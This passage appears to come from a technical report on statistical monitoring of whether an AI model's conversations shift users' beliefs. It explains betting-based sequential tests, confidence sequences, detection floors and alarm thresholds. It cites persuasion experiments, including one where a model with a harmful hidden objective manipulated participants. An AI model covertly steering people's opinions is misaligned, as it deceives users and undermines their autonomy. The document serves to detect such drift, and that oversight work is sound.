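For a drift of one point and a standard deviation of 22 points, μ is 0.01 and σ is 0.22. The best bet is then 0.01 / 0.0485, or about 0.21. The table shows the results for a gambler who makes this bet in six invented conversations.

| Conversation | Change in points | Factor | Wealth afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +12 | 1.025 | 1.025 |
| 2 | −5 | 0.990 | 1.014 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.014 |
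| 4 | +30 | 1.063 | 1.078 |
| 5 | −18 | 0.962 | 1.038 |
| 6 | +8 | 1.017 | 1.055 |

These six users moved up by 4.5 points on average, and the gambler gained 5.5 cents. If the true drift is one point, the gambler's wealth grows by about 0.1% per conversation. Over a day with 2,000 conversations, that growth typically multiplies it by about eight.

The proof of Ville's inequality counts a gambler with $35 as if they had $20, so the 5% bound would be loose if wealth often jumped far past the $20 threshold. With λ at 0.21, however, no single conversation can raise wealth by more than 21%, and most change it by less than 5%. If the average change is exactly zero and monitoring never ends, the true chance of a false alarm is therefore only slightly below 5%.

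### Comparison groups and tolerance bands

Testing the difference from a comparison group requires only a small change. Suppose the operator assigns each user to the assistant or the alternative by a fair coin flip. D is still the user's change divided by 100, but the operator reverses its sign for users in the comparison group. If U and C are the average changes, in points, among assistant users and comparison users, the average of D is (U − C) / 200, so the same bet tests whether the assistant moves users up more than the alternative does. News that moves both groups equally cancels on average, because it adds to D for half the users and subtracts for the other half.

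The operator can also cancel other predictable movement by using past data and a user's first rating to predict the second before the coin flip. It then bets on the actual second rating minus the predicted one, again with the sign reversed for comparison users. The actual and predicted ratings both lie between 0 and 100, so D stays between −1 and 1. A good prediction reduces the noise and lets the gambler bet more, and a bad one can't cause a false alarm because the coin flip gives it either sign with equal probability.

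For a tolerance of one point, the operator subtracts the tolerance before betting. One point of difference corresponds to 0.005 on the scale of D, so the bet against "the difference is at most one point" has the factor

1 + λ × (D − 0.005)

The gambler now wins only on the part of the drift beyond the tolerance. If the true difference is 1.2 points, only 0.2 points lie beyond it, so wealth grows very slowly. A second gambler bets in the other direction, with −D in place of D, to detect a difference below −1.

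The operator can give each gambler half of the starting dollar and add up their wealth. If the difference is inside the band, neither gambler has favourable odds, so the total is still a valid test supermartingale and the operator can raise an alarm when it reaches $20. One gambler usually loses almost everything, so the other must multiply its stake by about 40 to reach that total. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) runs similar mirrored bets in an audit of vision-language models. It keeps the two bets separate and applies the threshold of 1/α to each, so the overall chance of a false alarm can be as high as 2α.

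To claim that the drift is within the tolerance, the operator needs one gambler to bet against "the difference is at least one point" and another to bet against "the difference is at most minus one point", and both must reach $20. Each can start with a full dollar because at most one of the two statements can be true, and the operator is wrong only if it rejects that one.

### When nobody knows the size of the drift

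The bet of 0.21 is right for a drift of one point, but the operator doesn't know the true drift. The table shows the median wealth after one day of 2,000 conversations, for that bet and for the best bet for the true drift.

| True drift | Bet tuned to 1 point | Bet tuned to the true drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | $0.12 | $1.00 |
| 0.3 points | $0.42 | $1.20 |
| 0.5 points | $0.97 | $1.68 |
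| 1 point | $7.90 | $7.90 |
| 2 points | about $500 | about $3,600 |

If the true drift is 0.3 points, the gambler correctly bets that users are moving up but still loses more than half the money in a day. Losses hurt more than equal percentage gains help, because a 5% gain followed by a 5% loss leaves less than the gambler started with. The loss from noise grows with the square of the bet, while the gain from drift grows only in proportion to the bet, and the two are equal at twice the best bet. A bet tuned to a drift of one point is twice the best bet for a drift of half a point, so wealth tends to shrink whenever the true drift is below half a point. Wald's likelihood ratio has the same break-even point because its formula subtracts 0.5 from every change.

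In the first row, the median gambler is down to 12 cents even though the game is fair. The average over all gamblers is still one dollar, but a few lucky ones hold most of the money and produce the false alarms.

Betting too little does less harm than betting too much. A bet of half the best size still makes the logarithm of wealth grow at three-quarters of the best rate, so an operator in doubt should probably bet too little. If shifts of 0.3 points matter, the test should be tuned to that size, although it will then detect a larger drift more slowly than a test tuned to the larger drift would.

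A mixture avoids the choice by dividing the starting dollar among several bets. The operator could put a third each on bets tuned to 0.3, 1 and 3 points, with λ at 0.06, 0.21 and 0.61, and use the total. An average of fair games is fair, so the guarantee still holds. If the true drift is one point, the middle bet has to multiply its stake by about 60 instead of 20, which takes roughly 1,100 more conversations, or half a day. If the first guess was wrong and the true drift is 0.3 points, the single bet typically has a fiftieth of a cent left after ten days, while the mixture has about two dollars.

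With adaptive bets, the gambler learns the drift while betting. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas put the running mean and variance of past data into the formula for λ and cap the result, for instance at half or three-quarters of the largest permitted bet. For a one-sided null, λ must also never go below zero, because the null allows a downward drift and a bet on it could make money even when the null is true. The guarantee holds however poor the estimates are, but poor estimates reduce power. After one day, the running mean has a standard error of about half a point, so when the drift is one point, bets are often half or one and a half times the right size.

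A test designed for a very wide range of drifts needs stronger evidence to reject the null. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2020) gives an example with normally distributed data of known variance. At 2,000 observations, a mixture that spreads its weight over effects of about one standard deviation rejects the null when the average is 3.7 standard errors from zero. A test tuned to that sample size needs about 2.7, and an ordinary 5% test needs 1.96. In the service, one standard deviation would be a drift of 22 points, which nobody expects, so most of that mixture's weight would be wasted.

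### Confidence sequences

To estimate the size of the drift, which an alarm doesn't measure, the gambler can play a separate game against every possible average m, using D − m in place of D and betting in both directions. The averages whose games have not yet reached 20 form an interval. The true average leaves the interval only if its own game reaches 20, and the chance of that ever happening is at most 5%. So there is at least a 95% chance that every day's interval contains the true average. Statisticians call this series of intervals a confidence sequence. The operator can raise the alarm when the whole interval is above the tolerance, and can claim that the drift is small when the whole interval is inside the band.

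The table compares the margins on either side of the average with those of ordinary 95% intervals, which are valid only on one day chosen in advance. The wide version uses a formula from Ramdas and colleagues' paper on admissible inference, and the tuned version applies the same calculation to drifts of around one point. Both assume bell-curve data with a known standard deviation of 22 points.

| Day | Ordinary interval | Wide confidence sequence | Tuned confidence sequence |
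| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ±0.96 | ±1.81 | ±1.51 |
| 10 | ±0.30 | ±0.62 | ±0.49 |
| 100 | ±0.10 | ±0.21 | ±0.17 |

Being able to look every day therefore makes the margins one and a half to about two times as wide as those of the ordinary interval. This factor grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the sample size, which is slow enough that the intervals keep shrinking as data accumulate.

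Confidence sequences of this kind assume a constant average. If the drift changes during the test, the intervals from different days may no longer overlap, which is a sign of the change. The one-sided betting test assumes less, because its null hypothesis is only that the average is never above zero.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give exact confidence sequences for bounded data that don't rely on a bell-curve approximation. Asymptotic versions take a bell-curve formula like the one behind the table and replace the known standard deviation with an estimate from the data so far. Their guarantee is approximate and improves as the operator collects more data before the first look. With 2,000 conversations a day, the approximation is probably good from the start. Asymptotic versions are most useful when the bounds are so wide that an exact bet has to be tiny, as when the operator surveys one user in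 fifty and multiplies each correction by fifty. An ordinary interval recalculated every day lacks even this approximate guarantee, because its margin is too narrow for repeated looks.

### Multiplying and averaging e-values

Suppose an outside auditor and the operator test the same null hypothesis on separate users and end with e-values of 4 and 6. Neither is high enough to raise an alarm. But the results are independent, so the auditor and operator can multiply their e-values to get 24, which is above the threshold. In betting terms, the second gambler starts with the first one's winnings. Grünwald and colleagues show that multiplying is valid even if the first result influenced the decision to run the second test.

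Researchers using p-values can't use early results to decide whether to collect more data without invalidating the test. Chugg and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial with 50 patients and a p-value of 0.1, which encourages the boss to pay for 30 more patients. The standard ways of combining p-values are then invalid, because they assume that the second batch would have been collected regardless of the first batch's results.

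Multiplying e-values fails when they depend on each other. A bet that pays $2 or nothing with equal probability has an expected value of 1, but multiplying it by itself gives $4 or nothing, with an expected value of 2. An operator who asks the same users two questions about immigration and multiplies the resulting e-values makes a milder version of this mistake.

The average of e-values is an e-value, even if they depend on each other. The average of 4 and 6 is 5, which is well below the alarm threshold. The weights can be unequal, but the operator must fix them before seeing the data. If the e-values come from different questions, a large average is evidence that beliefs have drifted on at least one question, but it doesn't identify which.

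### Group-sequential designs and Bayes factors

Medical researchers would probably suggest a group-sequential design, such as Pocock's rule for a fixed number of looks. These designs are better than a confidence sequence when the looks are scheduled in advance. For ten daily looks, Pocock's threshold on the tenth day is about 2.56 standard errors, or 0.40 points in the service, against 0.49 points for the tuned confidence sequence. Other group-sequential designs set very strict thresholds for the early looks and keep the last one close to the ordinary 1.96. An auditor with a budget for ten days before an election should use a group-sequential design.

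A method called alpha-spending lets the timing of the looks vary by dividing the 5% over a planned total amount of data. But none of the 5% is left after the last planned look, so the method doesn't suit a monitor without an end date. According to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), an advantage of betting methods is that they limit false alarms without alpha-spending or a commitment to a sample size.

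Bayesians have long measured evidence with the Bayes factor, which they can update after every observation. It divides the probability of the data under the alternative by their probability under the null, averaging over a prior distribution for any parameters a hypothesis leaves unspecified. If the null is a single exact distribution, the Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio with only its numerator averaged over a prior, so it is an e-value and Ville's inequality applies.

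A null such as "zero or below" includes many distributions. Suppose an analyst gives half the prior weight under the null to a drift of 0 and half to a drift of −2 points. If the true drift is 0, the second half fits the data badly, so the Bayes factor's denominator is only about half of what it should be. The expected Bayes factor is then close to 2, and an alarm at 20 guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most about 10%, rather than 5%. Some priors avoid this problem, and Grünwald and colleagues show that the best e-values are generally Bayes factors with carefully matched priors.

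Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the assistant causes drift, and then sees a Bayes factor of 20, should end with odds of 1 to 5. An e-value of 20 doesn't generally allow this calculation, and it doesn't mean that the null hypothesis has a probability of 5%. A small e-value isn't evidence that the assistant is harmless either, since it may only reflect a badly chosen bet. Chugg and colleagues also accept that two analysts can get different e-values from the same data because they bet differently. This is manageable for a monitor as long as the written plan specifies the betting rule along with the null hypothesis.

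### What breaks the guarantee

The simplest way to break the guarantee is to choose a bet after seeing the result. Someone who bets 0.21 on every user who moved up and nothing on those who moved down will make money from noise alone. A less obvious version of the same mistake is to run five bets side by side and report whichever did best. The highest of the five is never more than their sum, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 under the null can be as high as 25%. Reporting the average of the five is valid.

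Changes to the definitions have the same effect when they apply to data already collected. If the operator drops a group of users because their answers look odd, or moves the deadline after seeing who replied late, it is in effect choosing its bets in hindsight. Changes that apply only to future data are safer. The operator can decide tonight to survey more users tomorrow, or to bet more on their answers, and keep the accumulated wealth. But a new question, user group or tolerance creates a new null hypothesis, so the wealth goes back to one dollar.

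Dependence between users is harder to notice. The proof requires the average to be at most zero given everything seen so far, which is stricter than requiring it to be zero over the year. Suppose the operator has no comparison group, and a news story raises every user's belief by 1.5 points for one day. The bet of 0.21 would typically multiply the test's wealth by about 60 that day and raise an alarm, even if another story moved beliefs back the next day.

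Betting once a day on the day's average would account for the dependence but would be far too slow. The daily average can be anywhere between −1 and 1, so the bet has to stay below 1, and with a drift of one point, wealth could grow by at most about 1% a day. Random assignment within each day works much better because the effect of the news then cancels out. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses a related idea to monitor credit-risk models. Its test takes each month's count as given, so a change in the overall level adds no evidence.

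Random assignment doesn't remove the dependence between one person's answers, so the operator still has to treat each user as one unit and place a single bet on the average of that user's answers. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* recommends the same approach for any block of dependent observations.

Real data can badly violate the assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed change detectors built from e-values on real forecasting data, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tried. Switching to another detector didn't help because the data didn't meet the premise of the guarantee. The paper recommends publishing every anytime-valid claim with the number of alarms on clean data, a check of the actual software under a true null over the full length of the monitoring, and a test for dependence.

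An operator with a comparison group can easily run such a check. The operator splits the comparison users at random into two halves, treats one half as if it had used the assistant, and runs the whole monitor on them. Both halves had the same experience, so any alarm is false. Over 1,000 random splits of the same data, the monitor should raise at most about 50 alarms. If it raises 200, the operator should look for the fault before trusting any alarm about the assistant.

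## How many conversations it takes to detect a small shift

The betting test limits false alarms however long it runs, but it detects small shifts slowly. It would detect a shift of ten points within hours, while a shift of a tenth of a point could take more than a year, because halving the shift quadruples the number of conversations the test needs.

### The waiting time

To raise an alarm, the gambler's wealth has to grow from 1 to 1/α, where α is the limit on false alarms. The logarithm of wealth therefore has to rise from 0 to log(1/α), which is about 3.0 for a 5% limit. With the best bet, λ = μ / (σ² + μ²), this logarithm grows by an average of μ² / (2σ² + 2μ²) per conversation. When the drift is small, μ² is negligible beside σ², so the growth is close to μ² / 2σ². Dividing the required rise by the growth per conversation gives the average wait:

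conversations ≈ 2 × variance × log(1/α) / drift²

In the running example, individual changes have a standard deviation of 22 points, so the variance is 484 and detecting a drift of one point takes about 2,900 conversations.

Adding a comparison group quadruples the number of conversations the test needs. The difference between one assistant user's change and one comparison user's change has twice the variance of a single change. The test therefore needs about 5,800 pairs of users to detect a one-point shift, and each pair takes two conversations.

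| Drift | Conversations, no comparison group | Conversations, with comparison group | Time with comparison group, at 2,000 a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 320 | 1,300 | Less than a day |
| 1 point | 2,900 | 11,600 | 6 days |
| 0.3 points | 32,000 | 129,000 | 9 weeks |
| 0.1 points | 290,000 | 1,160,000 | 19 months |

The formula assumes that the drift is constant from the first day, that every conversation comes from a different user, and that the operator has tuned the bet to the true drift. A bet half the ideal size lengthens the wait for an alarm by a third. "Drift" here means distance from the null hypothesis, so with a tolerance of one point, a true difference of 1.2 points counts as a drift of only 0.2 points and takes nearly five months to detect.

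These waits are averages, and individual waits vary a lot. With a one-point drift and no comparison group, half of all alarms come within about 2,200 conversations, but one in ten takes more than 5,800.

The standard deviation of 22 points is close to what experiments have found. Shen and colleagues measured 22.4 points in their main study and 21.0 in the replication with Gemini. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. The standard deviation was 25.0 points, or 22.6 when the interface pointed out the model's manipulative tactics. Without a comparison group, detecting a one-point drift takes about 2,600 conversations if the standard deviation is 21 points and about 3,700 if it is 25.

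Persuasion researchers rarely look for drifts this small. Smith and colleagues calculated that they needed about 260 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, which is nearly eight points. By the same calculation, detecting a one-point effect would take about 15,000 participants.

### The price of looking every day

The table compares the betting test with an ordinary one-sided test and Wald's two-boundary test, all with a 5% limit on false alarms and no comparison group. The ordinary test and Wald's test each have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drift.

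| Test | Conversations if the drift is one point | Conversations if there is no drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary test, one planned look | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Wald's test, two boundaries | 1,850 on average | 1,300 on average |
| Betting test, one boundary | 2,900 on average | Usually runs forever |

The betting test is about as fast as the ordinary one on average, but some of its alarms come late, which is a problem for anyone with a deadline. It needs about 4,200 conversations to have an 80% chance of raising an alarm. Checking after every conversation therefore requires about 40% more data than the ordinary test for the same power. An operator who doesn't know what size of drift to expect needs even more. The tuned confidence sequence in the last section was about 1.6 times as wide as an ordinary interval, and narrowing it to the same width takes about two and a half times as many conversations.

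In return, the operator can stop early when the drift is larger than expected. If the drift is three points, a bet tuned to one point raises the alarm after about 600 conversations on average, while the ordinary test would still need all 3,000.

Wald's test is the fastest of the three, but it misses a one-point drift one time in five and can't keep monitoring after it reaches a decision. It would suit a company that has to decide whether to release a new model and needs the test to conclude either that there is drift or that there isn't. Its figures in the table assume normally distributed data.

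### How far chatbots move people when told to

Whether these waits are acceptable depends on how large a drift is likely to be. The largest set of measurements comes from three UK experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to argue for a position. After conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, they measured participants' agreement with the position on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared it with a control group's.

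| Model | Average effect, in points |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model | About 6 |

The average effect across all the conditions was 9.4 points. The running example's test would detect an effect of that size in fewer than 200 conversations, even with a comparison group.

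The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the most useful comparison for a monitor. The researchers believe they are the same size and differ only in post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. In a direct comparison, the newer version moved people 3.5 points further. An ordinary update can therefore change how persuasive a model is, at least when someone tells it to persuade. An operator who ran both versions side by side would need about 950 conversations to detect a difference that large.

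Personalisation mattered much less. Giving the model information about the participant added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. A test with a comparison group would need about a month to detect the average effect.

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared newer models with human experts. The models moved people by about 14 points, which was 4.6 points more than elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The models wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Operators often adjust the length of replies, so a change meant to make answers more thorough could also make them more persuasive.

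The formula doesn't fit results like those of Chen and colleagues, who report changes in the share of people who take a side, because these changes depend on how many people start near the dividing line. In their minimum-wage experiment, the increase in opposition to a $15 minimum ranged from 11.7 percentage points for GPT-4.1 to 15.9 for Claude Sonnet 4. Opinions about candidates may also be harder to move than opinions about policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

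### Why ordinary use probably moves people less

All these models had instructions to persuade or to favour one side. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), a voice experiment with 616 people in the UK, is a better guide to ordinary use. Participants said whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked about it with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. A version of the chatbot with no assigned stance still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

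That scale ran from 0 to 10, so the shift equals 3.7 points out of 100. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 6 points. With a comparison group, the test in the running example would need roughly 850 conversations to detect a shift of 3.7 points, but 11,600 if the true shift were 1 point. When Frantzi and colleagues told the chatbot to hold the "not far enough" position, without telling it to persuade anyone, the shift grew to 9.6 points. When told to hold the opposite position, the chatbot moved people only 3.8 points the other way. The researchers suspect that the model produces better arguments for positions it already leans towards, although good arguments for the other side may be scarcer. They tested one topic and one model, which has since been retired.

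Some evidence suggests that even factual answers can move opinions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied summaries of historical events in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. According to Digital Watch's *How AI training data is influencing what users believe*, the study had about 1,900 participants, and those who read AI-written summaries had measurably different opinions afterward from those who read Wikipedia.

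The experiments with persuasive instructions probably overstate ordinary drift, partly because a model with no assigned side will often give arguments for both sides, which partly cancel out. The researchers also chose issues on which opinion had room to move. Smith and colleagues went further by using the eight statements that had produced the largest shifts in an earlier study, then steering participants towards topics on which they had low confidence. Their participants moved 15.3 points towards the model's hidden objective. With warnings about the model's tactics, the shift was only 3.3 points, so the size of an effect also depends on what people know about the chatbot.

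Attention is probably the biggest difference. The participants were paid to discuss a political issue for several minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up such demanding conversations outside a survey. For users who do discuss a topic on which the model leans to one side, a drift between a tenth of a point and a few points seems plausible, though nobody has measured it in a live service.

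### The detection floor

The detection floor is the smallest drift that a test can detect, on average, in a given period. Rearranging the formula for the wait gives

floor ≈ √(2 × variance × log(1/α) / conversations)

A comparison group of equal size doubles it.

| Period, at 2,000 conversations a day | Floor without comparison group | Floor with comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
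| One week | 0.46 points | 0.91 points |
| 30 days | 0.22 points | 0.44 points |
| One year | 0.06 points | 0.13 points |

In the earlier voting example, a shift of 0.3 points changed the margin by about one percentage point. Over a six-week election campaign, the floor with a comparison group is 0.37 points, so the test in the running example would probably detect a 0.3-point shift too late. About 3,100 surveys a day would lower the floor to 0.3 points.

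Running more surveys is the most obvious way to detect smaller shifts, but also the most expensive, since halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many surveys. The operator can at least make better use of its surveys by collecting half of the answers from each group. Even if only 1% of users get the comparison model, the operator can do this by surveying a larger share of them.

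Adjusting for users' first ratings reduces the standard deviation from 22 to about 20 points, which lowers the one-year floor from 0.13 to 0.11. The gain can be much larger for settled opinions. In the control group of the voice experiment, before-and-after opinions about feminism had a correlation of 0.94. If ratings on a 100-point scale had that correlation and a standard deviation of 25 points, adjustment would reduce the standard deviation to 8.5 points and the floor to about 0.05. That estimate is too optimistic for a live service, because the control group had no conversation that could change their answers. Still, an operator who can choose among several questions should prefer one that people answer consistently.

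Asking about the same issue in several ways also helps. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three ratings per issue. If each rating contains an independent random error of 10 points, averaging three would reduce the standard deviation of the changes from 22 to about 19 points. The floor would again fall to about 0.11, but users would answer six questions instead of two.

Pooling topics can lower the smallest detectable drift more than any of these adjustments, if the topics drift in the same direction. Suppose an assistant moves users slightly to the left on ten topics, by the same amount on each, and the operator surveys 2,000 different users a day on every topic. The pooled test can then detect a drift of 0.04 points. But if the assistant shifts users on only one of the ten topics, the pooled test can't detect the drift until it reaches 0.4 points, whereas a separate test of that topic would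 detect 0.13. The operator also has to choose the direction for each topic in advance, and people may disagree about which answer is the left-wing one.

None of these steps removes a systematic error. In the earlier example of selective response, half the users moved up five points and half moved down five. Response rates of 10.3% and 9.7% in the two halves would create a false drift of 0.15 points, which is above the one-year floor. Few operators could rule out a difference that small in response rates. The smallest drift worth reporting is therefore probably a few tenths of a point, however many surveys the operator runs.

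A drift below the floor may still matter for what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models persuaded people to sign real petitions and donate money. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the study found no evidence that a model's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour. An operator that cares about donations or votes should measure them directly.

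### Whether small effects add up

Most of the effect of a single conversation with an AI fades. About 40% remained after a month in the 2025 experiments, and 14% remained after five to ten months in the 2026 comparison with human experts. The 14% is uncertain because the interval around the remaining 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3. By then, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

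If an effect shrank by 60% every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The 14% suggests that part of the effect fades quickly and part lasts, although the two figures come from different experiments with different models.

How the effect of a conversation fades strongly affects the total shift in people who return to the same topic. Suppose a user discusses it once a month for a year, each conversation moves the user by 0.1 points, and the effects add up. Without fading, the total would reach 1.2 points. If each effect lost 60% of what remained each month, the total would never exceed 0.17 points. If the remaining share instead fell more gradually, from 40% after one month to 14% after ten, the total would be about 0.33 points.

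An operator who surveys users just before and after each conversation would measure a shift of only 0.1 points each time, which is below the one-year floor. A better design for slow drift is to keep users in the same group for a year and survey them at the end, when the difference could be 0.33 points. Even if first ratings no longer helped by then and the standard deviation was 25 points, the test would need about 140,000 users instead of 1.16 million conversations. However, the alarm comes a year late, and users who leave in the meantime can bias the comparison.

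Effects may not simply add up. The total would be smaller if people are less moved by an argument the second time they hear it. It could be larger if people come to trust an assistant they use often, or repeat its views to friends. An operator could test this by randomly giving some users the assistant for one month and others for twelve, then surveying everyone on the same date, but distinguishing a total of 0.33 points from one of 0.17 would take nearly 600,000 users.

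## Setting the alarm threshold from the costs of error

The tests described so far raise an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches $20, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. That 5% is only a convention from ordinary significance testing. It is probably stricter than necessary for deciding to read some transcripts, and much too lenient for publicly claiming that a company manipulates its users. A better threshold accounts for how much harm each kind of mistake does and how rare real drift is.

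### What the mistakes cost

A small drift can do more harm before the alarm than a large one, because the operator needs more evidence to detect it and the assistant goes on shifting beliefs in the meantime. In the running example, with a comparison group and 2,000 surveyed conversations a day, a three-point drift sets off the alarm in less than a day, but a drift of 0.3 points takes about nine weeks. If harm is proportional to the size of the shift and to how long it lasts, the smaller drift does ten times as much harm before the alarm.

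False alarms do harm in other ways. Somebody has to check the survey, read transcripts and repeat the analysis. If the operator needlessly goes back to an earlier model, users lose whatever the newer one did better, which might include more accurate medical answers. A developer falsely accused in public can lose customers and trust, and a later correction may not bring them back. Staff who see frequent false alarms also learn to ignore alarms. If they properly investigate only half of them, a test with 80% power effectively has 40% power.

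The operator pays for investigations and rollbacks, while users and the public bear most of the harm from a delayed alarm, so an operator who sets the threshold alone will tend to set it too high. An auditor who gains attention from accusations may set it too low. The threshold therefore belongs in the written plan, with the null hypothesis and the tolerance.

### What a stricter limit costs in time

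The average wait for an alarm is proportional to log(1/α), where α is the limit on false alarms. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.001 makes the limit fifty times stricter, but the logarithm rises only from 3.0 to 6.9, so the wait becomes about 2.3 times as long.

| Limit on false alarms | Alarm threshold | Wait for a 1-point drift | Wait for a 0.3-point drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $20 | 6 days | 9 weeks |
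| 1% | $100 | 9 days | 14 weeks |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | 13 days | 21 weeks |
| 0.01% | $10,000 | 18 days | 28 weeks |

Each tenfold cut in the limit adds the same amount of time, about four and a half days for a one-point drift and seven weeks for a drift of 0.3 points. An operator who worries mainly about drifts of a point or more can therefore use a very strict limit with little added delay. For smaller drifts, an operator who tightens the limit from 5% to 0.1% would have to run 2.3 times as many surveys a day to avoid a longer wait.

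### How many alarms are true

A 5% limit on false alarms does not mean that 95% of alarms are true. Suppose an operator monitors 1,000 streams, each for one topic, user group or model version, and 10 of them drift. With 80% power, the monitor detects 8 of these. The other 990 streams can produce false alarms.

| Limit on false alarms | True alarms | False alarms, at most | Share of alarms that are true |
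| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 1% | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1 | 89% |

At the 5% limit, about six alarms in seven could be false even though the test works exactly as promised.

To keep the power at 80% for a one-point drift, each stream needs about 17,000 conversations at the 5% limit and 36,000 at the strictest limit, 0.1%. If the operator stopped every stream at 17,000, the power at the 0.1% limit would be only about 26%, and the monitor would detect two or three of the ten drifts.

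The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how many of an AI service's streams really drift, which nobody knows. If 100 of the 1,000 drifted, 64% of alarms would be true even at the 5% limit. If only one did, fewer than half would be true at the 0.1% limit.

### A threshold from prior odds and costs

With a likelihood ratio, an auditor can calculate the threshold directly from the costs. Suppose for now that every real drift deserves an accusation. Let π be the probability of drift before the test, and call it a miss when the auditor stays silent about a real drift. Accusing is the cheaper choice if the probability of drift times the cost of a miss exceeds the probability of no drift times the cost of a false accusation. By Bayes' rule, the odds of drift after the test are the prior odds, π / (1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. So the auditor should accuse when

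likelihood ratio > (cost of a false accusation / cost of a miss) × (1 − π) / π

If one stream in a hundred drifts and a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 10 × 99 = 990. The threshold falls to 90 if one stream in ten drifts and rises to 9,990 if one in a thousand does.

The formula assumes that the auditor must decide now. At exactly 990, accusing and staying silent have the same expected cost, so it makes sense to wait another day if the extra data are cheap to collect and the delay does little harm.

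Even a ratio far above 990 supports only the claim that beliefs drifted. Suppose a quarter of real drifts come from manipulation and the rest from honest information. An auditor who is certain of the drift should then put the probability of manipulation at 25%. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed case of manipulation, the auditor should accuse only when that probability is above 10/11, or about 91%. Reaching that probability requires another kind of evidence, such as what the assistant told people.

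A general e-value can't replace the likelihood ratio in this formula, because its definition limits its expected value when there is no drift but not when there is. For example, a one-dollar lottery ticket that pays $1,000 with a probability of one in a thousand has an expected payoff of $1, so the payoff in dollars is a valid e-value for any null hypothesis. But the draw has nothing to do with users' beliefs, so if the ticket wins, the e-value is 1,000 and the probability of drift is still 1%.

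*Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2024) describes a less artificial case, an e-value that equals 20 when an ordinary p-value is at most 0.05 and 0 otherwise. A significant result gives an e-value of 20 whatever the test's power, but such a result is 16 times as likely with drift as without it if the power is 80%, and only twice as likely if the power is 10%.

The auditor can still justify a threshold of 990 for an e-value by adding up the harm from errors over many streams. At that threshold, the 990 streams without drift produce at most one false accusation on average, which does as much harm as missing all ten real drifts. With a lower threshold, false accusations could do more harm than the monitor could prevent by catching every drift.

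### Choosing the error level after seeing the data

Suppose an operator has planned a 5% limit and an internal investigation after any alarm. In the third week the government calls an early election, and the evidence of drift is stronger than anyone expected. The operator considers withdrawing the model, which would be a much more serious mistake if there were no drift, so it wants to claim that the evidence meets a stricter limit than 5%. An ordinary test doesn't allow this, even with a p-value of 0.0001, because its guarantee covers only a limit fixed in advance. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes the common habit of reporting the strictest of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 that the result satisfies, which breaks that guarantee.

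Grünwald proves that e-values allow the operator to choose afterwards. His rule starts from ℓ, the highest average loss that the operator will accept if there is no drift. After seeing the data, the operator takes the strongest action that satisfies

cost of the action if there is no drift ≤ e-value × ℓ

The loss is never more than the e-value times ℓ, and the e-value averages at most 1 when the null is true, so the loss then averages at most ℓ. This holds for any number of actions, and even if someone proposes a new one because of the data.

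In Grünwald's example, a health authority can vaccinate everyone over 60, everyone over 40 or the whole population. If the vaccine doesn't work well enough, these actions cost 20ℓ, 100ℓ and 500ℓ. An e-value of 140 permits vaccinating everyone over 40 but not the whole population. Suppose the authority used 1 divided by the p-value instead. It would then take the three actions at p-values of at most 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, and its average loss under the null would be

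(0.05 − 0.01) × 20ℓ + (0.01 − 0.002) × 100ℓ + 0.002 × 500ℓ = 2.6ℓ

With more actions to choose from, the average loss can grow without limit. In *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025) show that good rules for choosing the level after seeing the data must be based on e-values. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) credits Koning with proving that any p-value that remains valid under such choices is 1 divided by an e-value.

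The operator must choose the betting rule before seeing the data and must set ℓ without regard to the data. For example, an operator who sees an e-value of 90 can't raise ℓ slightly to permit an action that costs 100 times the original ℓ. Grünwald suggests setting ℓ to the cost of doing nothing when action was needed. For the auditor with 1,000 streams, that seems too high. A false accusation costs ten times as much as a miss, so the threshold would be only 10, and the 990 harmless streams could produce 99 false accusations. To raise the threshold to 990, the auditor has to set ℓ at about a hundredth of the cost of a miss.

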